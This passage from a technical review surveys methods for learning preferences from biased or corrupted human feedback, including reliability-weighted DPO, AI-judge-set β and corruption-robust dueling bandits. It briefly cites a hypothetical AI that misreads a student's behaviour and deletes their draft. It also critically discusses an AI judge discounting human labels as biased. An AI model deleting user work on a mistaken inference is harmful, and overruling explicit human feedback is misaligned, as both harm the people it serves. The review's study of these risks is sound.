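At 40%, the single-rate correction was worse than no correction and slightly worse than guessing. The per-pair method did far better, but the test favored it because the simulated errors followed the same general kind of rule that the method fits. The method's features measure how much two answers differ in length but not which one is longer, so it can't represent a judge who likes long answers and errs only when the longer one is worse. The theory is also somewhat circular, because Xu and colleagues' proof that the method recovers true preferences assumes an accurate model of the flips, and their proof that it learns the flips assumes accurate preferences.

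Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and give every label its own weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the true preference agrees with the label, the model assigns the label a probability of

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 1/2 removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. A rationality parameter β can also keep a label or remove its influence, but it can reverse one only if β is negative. Training keeps the weight at 1 for labels that match the fitted model's prediction or only mildly contradict it, and lowers the weight for the rest. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10 to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew.

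They also prove a limit on how reliably we can detect a flip from a single label, since a flipped label on a close pair looks just like an ordinary mistake. Suppose we know the true score gap *d* between two answers and think the label is as likely to be flipped as not. Any method of deciding whether it is flipped is then wrong at least 1/(1 + e^|d|) of the time, which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3.

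A bias shared by most annotators is a more basic problem. Luo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the first fit, trained on all the labels, already points in the right direction. The first fit will learn a shared bias, and the method may then mark the sound labels as errors. Estimating each annotator's reliability doesn't avoid this. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns a β for each annotator, from −1 for someone who tends to pick the worse answer, through 0 for someone who guesses, to 1 for someone who chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But, as in the reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann described, multiplying every utility and every β by −1 leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so we can't tell from the choices alone which of two opposed groups is right.

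### Specifying or learning a bias

Choices alone don't separate values from errors, so correcting for bias requires an assumption about how people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made this assumption explicit in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One bias they modeled was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 vs. 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.4 vs. 3.2). People who discount this way make plans and then abandon them when a temptation is near.

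In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated person ate out three times, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random noise infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model, which also allowed for temptation, gave only a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, though this rises if we assume in advance that large random errors are unlikely. In a related experiment, 120 people judged why someone had headed for the café and then turned off at the doughnut shop, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

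Building an assumed human bias into a reward model is risky if the assumption is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI system that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

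They therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid, trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, and used it to infer what they valued. They then measured the share of the available reward that a planner could earn by relying on the inferred values. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, the planner earned 89.5% with the learned model when that model had been trained on many tasks with known rewards, and about 86% when it had not. The planner earned 67.0% with a model that assumed perfect rationality, and 79.7% with one that assumed random noise.

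Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact model of a rational person earned 98.1% and the learned models about 87%. But the exact model earned only 8.7% when the otherwise rational person made random slips, while the learned model earned 91.4%. Learning also required either known rewards or a model of a rational person to start from. With neither, the learned model earned just 2.6%.

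A learner can infer more about people's values from biased behavior than from unbiased behavior if it models the bias correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated drivers who put different values on speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between the same two cars however much they valued speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their values. Short-sighted drivers overtook by leaving the road if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. If the learner knew how short-sighted they were, their driving gave it half of the information needed to distinguish four possible sets of values.

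The benefit depends on having the right model. With the wrong one, the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. These results all come from simulated people planning routes, but a judge comparing two chatbot answers may have dozens of biases that nobody has written as a formula. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest using large AI models to help construct a model of what an evaluator believes about the system they are evaluating.

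### Lowering β where an AI judge suspects bias

Horter and colleagues also rely on an AI model, but only to estimate how likely it is that bias influenced a particular choice. They call this estimate D and use it to set β for that choice:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and *k* controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets they used θ = 0.40 and k = 30, so β drops steeply, from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5. The loss for each label is −log σ(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))), so a label with low β has little influence on the scores. Some dueling-bandit algorithms also weight comparisons, but by the learner's uncertainty, as the next section explains.

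The smaller dataset, BRU, contains the 205 questions mentioned earlier and covers eight biases, including the one in the Linda problem. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases after Horter and colleagues removed stereotyping. For CogBias, they treated the option that the dataset's own metric scores as least biased as the sound answer. They simulated the annotators by giving each training question three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the sound answer.

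ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking judged the BRU answers and identified the biased one 98% of the time. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which consistently scored some biases in the wrong direction. They therefore checked it on 20 labelled examples per bias and reversed its scores where necessary. After this calibration, it identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs.

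They then trained a reward model and used it to fine-tune a related Mistral model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave the sound answer on 2,900 CogBias test questions. Before fine-tuning, the model did so 42.4% of the time.

| Sound to biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

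When β was fixed and a quarter of the labels were sound, fewer than 2% of the answers were sound, which is the amplification described in the previous section. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, nor did random values. On BRU, adjusting β gave 49.2% sound answers, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed β. That was 8.3 points above the model before fine-tuning, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant. The CogBias version lost almost nothing on TruthfulQA. The method also worked with another model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 45.8% to 60.0%.

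### When one sound label can outweigh three

A short calculation shows when the method works. Take one question with one sound label and three biased ones, and let *x* be the sound answer's lead in score. The total loss is

−log σ(β₁x) − 3 log σ(−β₂x)

where β₁ belongs to the sound label and β₂ to the biased ones. At x = 0, the slope of this loss is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. The loss has a single minimum, so the best *x* is positive only if the slope at zero is negative, that is, if β₁ is more than three times as large as β₂. With five biased labels, it has to be more than five times as large.

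The next table applies Horter and colleagues' CogBias settings, with β₁ = 1.

| D for the biased labels | β₂ | Fitted lead of the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | −1.1 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 | 5.6 |

The sound answer takes the lead at D = 0.42. Lowering β equally for all four labels never helps, because the ratio between their β values stays at 1. This explains why the other fixed values failed. It also explains the result of a further test on BRU, in which Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question invited bias and ignored which answer the annotator had chosen. The model gave 9.4% sound answers, about the same as with no adjustment.

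The experiment guaranteed that every training question had a sound label. Many real pairs have only one label, and if that label is biased, a low β only weakens it, so the reward model has to learn the right answer from other questions. Luo and colleagues' weights can reverse the label, which would provide evidence for the sound answer, but a mistaken reversal would do more damage than a mistaken low weight.

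### How much depends on the detector

Horter and colleagues argue that a rough detector is enough. They added noise to the Mistral judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They then measured how far β moved in the right direction when the judge was right, and divided that by how far it moved in the wrong direction when the judge was wrong. The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12 but stayed above 1. This is weak evidence, because they recalculated β without training new models. Also, when biased labels outnumber sound ones three to one, the method needs β to be three times as large for the sound labels, and a ratio above 1 doesn't show that it is.

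For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. So the method can work with a judge that is poor on average, but it corrects a particular bias only if the judge is good at recognising that bias. Horter and colleagues point out that a useless judge did no further harm, but only 1.8% of the model's answers were sound with fixed β, so there was little room for it to get worse.

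Calibration is also less reliable for weak judges. If the direction of the scores depends on a majority of the 20 examples, a judge with 55% accuracy on some bias has about a 25% chance of getting fewer than half right. Calibration would then reverse scores that were slightly better than chance. At 70% accuracy, the risk is only 2%.

A harder objection is that the detector and whoever calibrates it determine whose judgement counts. With k = 30, the method gives almost no weight to labels the judge flags as biased, so the reward model learns mostly from people who agree with the judge. The judge picked the less biased answer in 82% of validation pairs, while the model trained on the weighted labels gave the sound answer to 68% of test questions. The two figures come from different questions, but they suggest that training on the judge's choices alone might have worked at least as well. Horter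 and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so it is unclear what the human labels added.

They acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule explicit feedback, but respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where the biased answer is a logical mistake. But the formula isn't limited to such cases, because the judge can produce a D for any comparison. It could flag the choice of a patient who knowingly prefers a plain explanation to a more exact one, and that choice would then hardly count.

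The judge may also share the annotators' biases. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up human biases in training, but expect recognising a bias to be easier than avoiding it. The weak results on some biases show that this isn't always true of a small model. A bias that both people and AI models fail to notice would also keep its full weight. A developer could instead use the detector to choose which comparisons a second person should check. This would leave the decision with people, although the second person might share the first one's bias.

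## Dueling bandits when some answers are flipped

To correct a reward model, a developer has to know something about the errors, such as how often they occur or which pairs they affect. One line of research on dueling bandits assumes only that the number of false answers is limited, and allows them to occur wherever they do the most damage.

### A budget of false answers

In each round, the person's true answer is drawn at random from the choice model, which already includes ordinary slips. An adversary then decides whether the learner receives this answer or its opposite. The adversary can flip at most C answers in T rounds, where C is called the corruption budget. The learner never finds out which answers were flipped, and its regret still depends on the true utilities.

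The adversary represents the worst possible human error, though few annotators give wrong answers on purpose. A guarantee against it also covers a tired annotator who gets 100 answers wrong in a row, or a group with a shared prejudice, as long as the total number of wrong answers stays within C. The drawback is that the guarantee is pessimistic, since real errors rarely do as much damage as an adversary's would.

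Researchers first studied such budgets for ordinary bandits, where the learner tries one option at a time and receives a numerical reward. According to *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), a small amount of corruption can make standard algorithms discard the best option. Dueling bandits have the same weakness. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) describes a simple algorithm for clean answers that compares all options in turn and permanently drops any option that a rival seems to beat. With ten options and a 5% allowance for error, it drops the best option after about 53 straight losses to the same rival. If the best option would have won 73% of those comparisons, the adversary needs to flip only about 39 answers. Regret then grows linearly because the learner never shows the best option again.

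### Early and late adversaries

An early adversary decides what to corrupt before the learner picks a pair, while a late adversary decides after seeing the pair and the true answer. Papers often call the early adversary weak and the late one strong.

The difference matters when the learner picks pairs partly at random. To be sure of corrupting a particular comparison, an early adversary has to corrupt it in every round, including rounds in which the learner asks about another pair, and all of these corruptions count towards the budget. In Saha and Gaillard's definition, C adds up every changed outcome between the best option and its rivals, so with ten options a single round can add nine to C. For a late adversary, only corrupted answers that the learner receives count. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*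 that the late count is therefore never larger than the early one.

Human error looks more like flips chosen after the pair is known, because people misjudge the options in front of them. For example, an annotator who favors long answers errs only when the worse answer is longer.

### Guarantees for a fixed list of options

In 2021, Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil extended the budget model to dueling bandits with an early adversary and a fixed list of K options. Let Δ be the best option's winning margin over a rival, so that Δ = 0.1 means it wins 60% of the time. In their bound, as Saha and Gaillard state it, flips add regret of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest margin over any rival.

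Saha and Gaillard reduced this to 2C. Their algorithm runs two copies of an ordinary bandit method, one for each side of the duel. Each copy treats a loss as a cost and picks options at random, with lower probabilities for options that have lost more. No probability ever reaches zero, so an option that flips have discredited can recover. The total regret is at most

sum over rivals of (4 log T + 12)/Δ + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C

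where Δ_min is the smallest margin. For ten options, margins of 0.1 and a million rounds, this comes to about 6,100 + 2C, or 8,100 with 1,000 flips. They count half the regret defined earlier, so a learner that never showed the best option would lose 100,000. The older bound is no use here, because its flip term alone is about a million, ignoring constants.

Neither algorithm needs C as an input. But both learn about each option separately, which is impractical for a chatbot that writes new answers to every prompt.

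### How weights limit the damage of a false answer

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow the options to change in every round and the adversary to act late. They describe each option by *d* known numbers, its features. For a film, these might include its length, its age and how much of it is comedy. An option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner has to find the *d* coefficients of that sum. In each round, the algorithm takes four steps:

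1. **Fit the coefficients.** It finds the coefficients that make all earlier answers most probable, with a small penalty on large values. Each answer counts in proportion to a weight *w* between 0 and 1.
2. **Measure uncertainty.** For every possible pair, it takes the difference *x* between the two options' features and calculates U = √(xᵀM⁻¹x). The matrix M adds up w × xxᵀ over all earlier comparisons, apart from constants. U is large if few earlier pairs differed in the same features.
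3. **Choose a pair.** It shows the pair with the highest sum of both estimated utilities and an exploration bonus proportional to U. The bonus leads it to try promising options that it knows little about.
4. **Weight the answer.** The new answer gets the weight w = min(1, m/U), where *m* is a cap fixed in advance.

A flipped answer does the most damage when the learner has little other evidence about the same features. One flip can shift the fitted coefficients by at most w × U, up to a constant, relative to the uncertainty of the estimate. The weight w keeps this product at or below *m*, so C flips together shift them by at most mC. Di and colleagues set *m* to about √d/C, which limits the total shift to about √d. Random variation in unflipped answers causes an error of about the same size, so the exploration bonus doesn't have to grow with C.

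Suppose there are 25 features and a budget of 100 flips, so *m* is 0.05. The table shows a learner that repeatedly queries the same pair, with the remaining constants set to 1.

| Earlier answers about the pair | Weight of the next answer | Its influence | Its influence without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 760 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

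Without weights, the first answer has 20 times as much influence as the cap allows, and an adversary would use its limited flips on answers like that. He et al., who developed these weights for ordinary bandits, explain that earlier methods had to allow for a shift of order C, which added regret of order C√T. With 1,000 flips in a million rounds, C√T is also a million, so the guarantee is worthless.

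Di and colleagues' weights depend only on the pair being compared, so the algorithm doesn't detect flips and discounts a true answer as much as a false one about the same pair. Their description of the weights as scepticism towards untrustworthy answers is therefore a little misleading. Luo and colleagues' weights for reward models, by contrast, fall when a label contradicts the fitted model. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, warns that robust methods could filter out legitimate minority views as noise. Ignoring the answer has an advantage in this respect, because Di and colleagues' algorithm gives an unusual answer as much weight as a popular one about the same pair.

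### What the flips cost

Di and colleagues prove that regret, measured in utility instead of choice probability, is at most of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the link function. The d√T term is the usual regret from learning *d* coefficients. The dC term comes from the discounting, which makes the learner show unfamiliar options more times before its estimates of them are reliable. The bound therefore grows by order *d* for each flip in the budget, even if no flips occur.

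In a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so a budget of 1,000 flips, or one answer in a thousand, adds about as much to the regret bound as ordinary learning does. If the adversary can flip 5% of answers, C is 50,000 and the bound is 51,000d, nearly all of it due to flips. At that rate C grows in proportion to T, so the bound is linear in T, and more rounds don't bring it below about 0.05d per round.

No algorithm can improve on the dC term in general. To prove this, Di and colleagues use *d* equally good options, except that one is slightly better than the rest. The first C times the best option appears, the adversary makes the answer a coin toss, which in their example means flipping a third of its wins. During this time the learner gets no evidence about which option is best. Each round shows two options, so after Cd/4 rounds at least half of the options have appeared fewer than C times, and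 the best one may be among them. The attack needs few flips because the adversary acts after the options are chosen and can flip answers only when the best option appears.

The omitted factor is 1/κ, where κ is the lowest slope of the link function over the possible differences in utility. On the logistic curve, if utilities can differ by up to 4, κ is about 0.018 and the factor makes the bound about 57 times as large. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes this factor from the √T term, because a learner that mostly compares good options with each other sees small utility differences, where the curve is steep. The factor remains in the flip term because a late adversary can wait for a pair with very different utilities, where the curve is nearly flat.

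Random flips at a constant rate of 5% are much less harmful than flips chosen by an adversary, because they only shrink majorities, as in Wu's label-swapping experiment. Saha and Gaillard's bound then applies with C = 0 and all margins multiplied by 0.9. In the example with ten options, total regret rises from about 6,100 to 7,600. With an adversary whose budget is 50,000, the bound exceeds 100,000, the regret of a learner that never shows the best option. An adversary that flips 5% of answers can also turn a 54% majority into 49% by flipping only answers that favor the winner.

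The number of wrong answers is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Annotators contradict themselves and each other far more often than once in a thousand answers, but the budget only has to cover errors that the choice model doesn't already allow for.

### When nobody knows C

Di and colleagues' algorithm uses C to set its cap, so a developer who doesn't know C has to pick a tolerance instead. If the true number of flips is at or below the tolerance, regret is of order d√T plus d times the tolerance. If it is higher, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow linearly with T. A tolerance of √T keeps regret at order d√T, which over a million rounds allows for 1,000 flips.

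Protecting against more flips can increase regret when the answers are clean. He et al. prove, for ordinary linear bandits, that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean answers can't also guarantee sublinear regret once C reaches the order of √T. Roughly, this is because a learner can keep its regret low only by rarely showing options that look bad. If the best option looks bad, a late adversary can keep it looking that way by flipping a few answers on those rare occasions. Showing such options more often makes the learner harder to fool but wastes more rounds when no answers are flipped.

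The proof does not rule out such a learner, and He and colleagues note that an algorithm with regret of order T^(3/4) on clean answers might keep its regret sublinear when more answers are flipped. Cheng and colleagues find a similar trade-off in Yue and Joachims' method when the corruption affects perceived utility, which the next section covers. With the settings they analyze for unknown corruption, the method's regret on clean answers can be at least of order T^(3/4).

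No learner can handle an unlimited C, even if the developer accepts much worse performance when no answers are flipped. If an adversary can flip every answer, the data fit the true utilities and the reversed utilities equally well, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, so any learner must do badly in one of the two cases.

Against an early adversary, a learner can do well without being given C, as Saha and Gaillard's result shows for a fixed list. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) reports similar results for ordinary bandits with features. One gives regret of order d√T + d^(3/2)C when the sets of options are independent draws from the same distribution. There is a general technique for converting an algorithm that requires C into one that does not, but according to Di and colleagues, it fails against a late adversary. This limitation matters because late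 adversaries are the better model of human error.

### Simulated attacks

Di and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations with five features, 32 options and 2,000 rounds. The adversary could flip 45 answers, about √T, and used one of four attacks:

- flip the first 45 answers;
- flip answers at random until the budget runs out;
- flip only answers that favour the truly better option, leaving natural slips alone;
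- make one inferior option win all its comparisons until the budget runs out.

Averaged over ten runs, the weighted algorithm had lower regret under every attack than three algorithms designed for clean answers. One of these, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule but doesn't weight the answers, so the comparison is good evidence that the weights help. Another, CoLSTIM, had the second-lowest regret under the first two attacks but was the most easily misled by a false favourite. The third attack caused much higher regret because the learner saw only wrong answers at the start. In a separate test with 20 to 200 flips at the start of the run, regret rose roughly linearly with C, as the theory predicts.

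Di and colleagues gave the rival algorithms an advantage by tuning them separately for each attack, while setting the weighted algorithm's cap from C alone. However, the weighted algorithm was given the true C, and they don't report how it performs when given a wrong value. The simulated utilities also followed the assumed formula exactly. With real people, nobody knows which features determine utility, and a poor choice of features would cause further errors.

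### Delayed answers and rare bad outcomes

Two papers from 2026 extend the method to harder conditions. Oh studies answers that arrive late and options with some features that are revealed only after the choice. In food delivery, for example, the learner observes only afterwards whether the meal was still hot. A single cap handles both flips and delays, and once the learner can predict the missing features well enough, regret is of order d(√T + C + D). If an adversary controls the delays, D is the square root of the total delay in rounds, so 10,000 rounds of delay add about as much regret as 100 flips. In simulations, Oh's method beat Di and colleagues' algorithm, which ignores delays.

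Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the weights to an agent that learns from comparisons between its behaviour and a fixed reference. They measure success by the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, instead of the overall average. Flips do more harm under this measure because they can distort the agent's estimate of the outcomes that count most. For the worst 5%, the learning term in their bound grows by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, while the flip term grows by a factor of 20. In a million rounds, about 220 flips add as much to the bound as ordinary learning, down from 1,000. In their simulations, the weights reduced regret under all four attacks they tried.

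Both extensions still depend on knowing C. Oh's method doesn't require knowing whether delays are random or deliberate, but it sets its cap from C + D, and Ni and Lai's algorithm must be given an upper limit on the number of flips in advance.

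## Dueling bandits when people misjudge the options but improve

Cheng and colleagues assume milder errors than those of an adversary who can flip any answer. Their user tries to choose well but misjudges what the options are worth, as the traveller did with the hotel photographs, and these misjudgements shrink with experience. In the worst case, this milder assumption helps little unless the errors shrink quickly.

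### A limit on error that falls over time

As explained earlier, Cheng and colleagues add an error *c* to the difference in utility inside the link function. The error can depend on the pair, on the true utilities and on everything that happened in earlier rounds, so it can be as badly timed as a late adversary's flips. The only restriction is that in round *t* its size is at most

constant × t^(ρ−1)

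where the imperfection rate ρ lies between 0 and 1. The table sets the constant to 1. Its last column gives the larger of √T and T^ρ for 100,000 rounds, which matters for the regret bound below.

| ρ | Limit in round 100 | Limit in round 10,000 | Larger of √T and T^ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 316 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 5,623 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |

Suppose *a* is better than *b* by 1, so that 73% of choices should favour it. At ρ = 0.75, the largest error allowed lowers this to 66% in round 100 and 71% in round 10,000. But if *a* is better by less than the error limit, the error can give *b* the majority, so the user can't reliably tell which is better. The limit halves each time the number of rounds grows 16-fold at ρ = 0.75, and each time it grows 1,024-fold at ρ = 0.9.

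An error in perceived utility has a weaker effect than a flip because it only changes the probability of an answer. On the logistic curve, that probability changes by at most a quarter of the error. At ρ = 0.75, the errors allowed over 100,000 rounds add up to about 7,500, so they change at most about 1,900 answers on average.

The options vary continuously along *d* settings, as in Yue and Joachims' original problem. Cheng and colleagues also assume that utility is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and falls at least as fast as some multiple of the squared distance from it.

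### Why fading errors are still costly

Cheng and colleagues prove that regret can be at least of order

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

for any learner, even one that knows ρ. The √T comes from ordinary random slips, so lowering ρ below 0.5 doesn't improve the bound. At ρ = 1 the error need not fade and regret can be linear, and the next section is about biases of this kind.

The proof relies on small errors that hide which of two utility functions is the true one. A simplified version has one setting, 100,000 rounds and ρ = 0.75, so the limit in the last round is 0.056. Suppose a café can vary the sweetness of a drink from −0.168 to 0.168 around its standard recipe. One customer's ideal is the sweetest version and another's is the least sweet. For both, a drink's value falls by half the square of its distance from their ideal.

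When a customer compares two drinks with sweetness *a* and *b*, the only part of the utility difference that depends on the customer's ideal is 0.168 × (a − b) for one customer and −0.168 × (a − b) for the other. Its size is at most 0.056, so the errors can cancel it in every comparison, in which case both customers make the same choices. A café that can't tell them apart does best on average by always serving the standard recipe, which gives each customer 0.014 less utility than their ideal. With two drinks per round, the café loses about 2,800 in utility over 100,000 rounds, or half of T^ρ.

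The errors in this example don't need to fade, because they stay within the last round's limit in every round, even though the model allows larger errors earlier. Knowing that errors fade therefore doesn't help the learner.

The full proof has *d* settings, each with two possible ideals. It first considers a user who gives numerical ratings, then extends the result to comparisons. The factor of *d* in front of T^ρ seems less certain than the rest of the result, because the proof allows for the error needed to hide one setting, and hiding all *d* in the same comparison can take *d* times as much. If we narrow the range of the settings to keep the error within the limit, the factor of *d* disappears, but regret still grows like T^ρ.

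### Why this is only a hint

Cheng and colleagues say their bound "hints" that fading error is no easier to learn from than adversarial error. Their bound has the same form as the lower bounds for flipped answers, with T^ρ in place of the corruption budget C. But the bounds for flipped answers are for a fixed list of options or for linear utilities (weighted sums of features), and they apply when an adversary can reverse an answer outright.

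A proper comparison would keep the problem the same and remove only the requirement that errors fade. Fading errors are a special case of arbitrary errors with the same total, so in the worst case they can't be harder, though they could be easier. Cheng and colleagues know of no algorithm that achieves regret of order d√T + dT^ρ against arbitrary errors when utility is strongly concave, and they leave finding one to future work.

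The hint is stronger for linear utilities, for which Cheng and colleagues prove the same lower bound. An adversary who flips answers with the right probability can imitate any error in perceived utility, so Di and colleagues' algorithm should also work for fading errors. Its regret bound grows like T^ρ when the number of flips does. Fading therefore doesn't seem to slow the growth of regret at all when utilities are linear.

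### How RoSMID learns

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm is called RoSMID, short for Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling. It adapts a 2017 method that assumes accurate users. RoSMID keeps one current option and tries to move it uphill. In each round, it does the following:

1. **Perturb the current option.** It picks a random direction and a trial option a short distance away. The distance shrinks over time, and is shorter near the edge of the allowed range.
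2. **Ask for a comparison.** It shows the user the current option and the trial option.
3. **Estimate a gradient.** It combines the answer with the direction of the trial, multiplies by *d* and divides by the distance. This gives a very rough estimate of which way utility rises, and how steeply.
4. **Take a step.** It moves the current option according to this estimate, scaled by a step factor of √(log T) / (d × T^max(0.5, ρ)).

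It may seem strange that one win or loss can measure a slope. Suppose there is one setting, and a trial at distance δ wins with probability 1/2 + kδ if it is uphill and 1/2 − kδ if it is downhill. Count an uphill win as 1/δ, a downhill win as −1/δ, and a loss as 0. Both directions are equally likely, so the average is

½ × (1/2 + kδ)/δ − ½ × (1/2 − kδ)/δ = k

which is the slope of the winning probability. A single estimate is nearly useless, since at δ = 0.1 it can only be 10, −10 or 0. The algorithm therefore takes small steps so that many estimates average out.

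Dividing by δ also magnifies the user's errors. An error of 0.1 changes the winning probability by up to 0.025, which at δ = 0.1 changes the average estimate by up to 0.25. Late in a run, the trial distance δ shrinks like 1/√t and the limit on the user's error shrinks like t^(ρ−1). If ρ is above 0.5, the error limit shrinks more slowly than δ, so the possible distortion of the gradient grows over time even though the user is improving.

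A smaller step factor helps because each distorted estimate moves the current option less and the trial distance, which depends on the same factor, stays larger. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the step factor is about 18 times smaller at ρ = 0.75 than at ρ = 0.5, and late trials are about four times as far from the current option.

### Decision error and feedback error

To bound the regret, Cheng and colleagues split it into two parts. With η for the step factor and K₀ for a constant that depends on the problem, the first part, the decision error, is about

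K₀ × log T / η + 8d² × η × T

The learner would incur this regret even if the user perceived every option correctly. The first term comes from moving slowly towards the best option, and the second from overreacting to random slips. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the two terms balance when η is about 1/(d√T), and the algorithm uses this value for ρ up to 0.5. For larger ρ, the algorithm moves more slowly, and the first term grows to order dT^ρ.

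The second part, the feedback error, is the sum over all rounds of the gradient's distortion multiplied by the distance between the current option and the best one. A distorted gradient therefore adds little to this error when the current option is close to the best one. Because utility is strongly concave, any option with nearly the best utility is also close to the best option.

This makes the argument circular, because a bound on regret limits the distance, which limits the feedback error, which limits regret. Cheng and colleagues therefore start from a crude bound on regret and improve it repeatedly. At ρ = 0.75, successive passes lower the exponent of T from 0.94 to 0.84 to 0.80, and further passes bring it toward 0.75. Only this last stage of the proof requires the errors to fade.

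The final bound matches the lower bound except for logarithms and constants, but the constants are large. With five settings, 100,000 rounds and ρ = 0.75, the bound is about 14 million, multiplied by a further constant that depends on the problem, while the regret can't exceed 100,000. The result therefore describes how regret grows in extremely long runs but guarantees nothing about runs of ordinary length.

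### Choosing a step size when ρ is unknown

RoSMID uses ρ to set its step factor, but a developer can't read ρ off the answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore also analyse a version with a setting *q* between 0.5 and 1, which replaces the exponent max(0.5, ρ) in the step factor. For this version they assume only that the total error is at most of order T^ρ, so the errors can come at any time. Regret is then at most of order

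d × T^q + √d × T^((1−q)/2 + ρ) + d × T^ρ

ignoring logarithms. It stays sublinear as long as ρ is below (1 + q)/2. A larger *q* thus protects against more error, but Cheng and colleagues prove that for some users it also raises regret to at least order T^q when the user makes no errors at all. The table gives both sides of this trade-off for 100,000 rounds, without constants.

| Setting *q* | Total error must stay below | Regret without errors |
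|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,623 | 316 |
| 0.8 | 31,623 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 56,234 | 31,623 |

Other algorithms face a trade-off too. Suppose a learner has settled on the option that looks best, but the user's true favourite is some distance away. If the learner tries an option at distance *x* in that direction, an error of about *x* can hide that option's advantage. If the current option really were the best, the same trial would add only x²/2 to the regret. For example, 100,000 trials at a distance of 0.056 add about 158 to the regret on clean answers, and an adversary needs a total error of about 5,600 to hide what those trials would have revealed. More generally, Cheng and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret without errors is at most of order T^q, a total error of order T^((1+q)/2) can make its regret linear in T.

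RoSMID tolerates errors up to this limit, though the best possible trade-off at lower levels of error is unknown. The limit is higher than the limit of about √T that He and colleagues proved for linear bandits. The curvature of the utility function explains the difference. A learner can keep trying options near a smooth peak with very little regret, while an adversary has to add error to every trial to hide the results. With linear utilities, the regret from a trial is about as large as the error needed to hide its result.

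Yue and Joachims' method, which needs only concave utility, can tolerate the same total error as RoSMID, nearly T^(3/4), but with higher regret on clean answers: T^(3/4), compared with √T for RoSMID.

### Simulated users

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated users with five settings, averaging five runs of 100,000 rounds. Utility had a single peak, and the link function was logistic. When RoSMID was given ρ, they estimated how fast regret was growing at the end of the run. The estimated exponent of T was below ρ for every ρ from 0.5 up to but not including 1, which agrees with the upper bound.

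They then withheld ρ and compared RoSMID at *q* = 0.5 with three other methods, for users with ρ of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. RoSMID had the lowest regret, and Sparring was a close second. Sparring lets two ordinary bandit algorithms each choose one side of the duel, and it has no theoretical guarantee. Yue and Joachims' method also kept its regret sublinear. Doubler, an older way of turning a duel into an ordinary bandit problem, did worst, probably because its guarantee requires a linear link function.

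In further runs, regret grew more slowly at *q* = 0.8 than at *q* = 0.9 for users with ρ = 0.5, but it became linear for users with ρ = 0.95.

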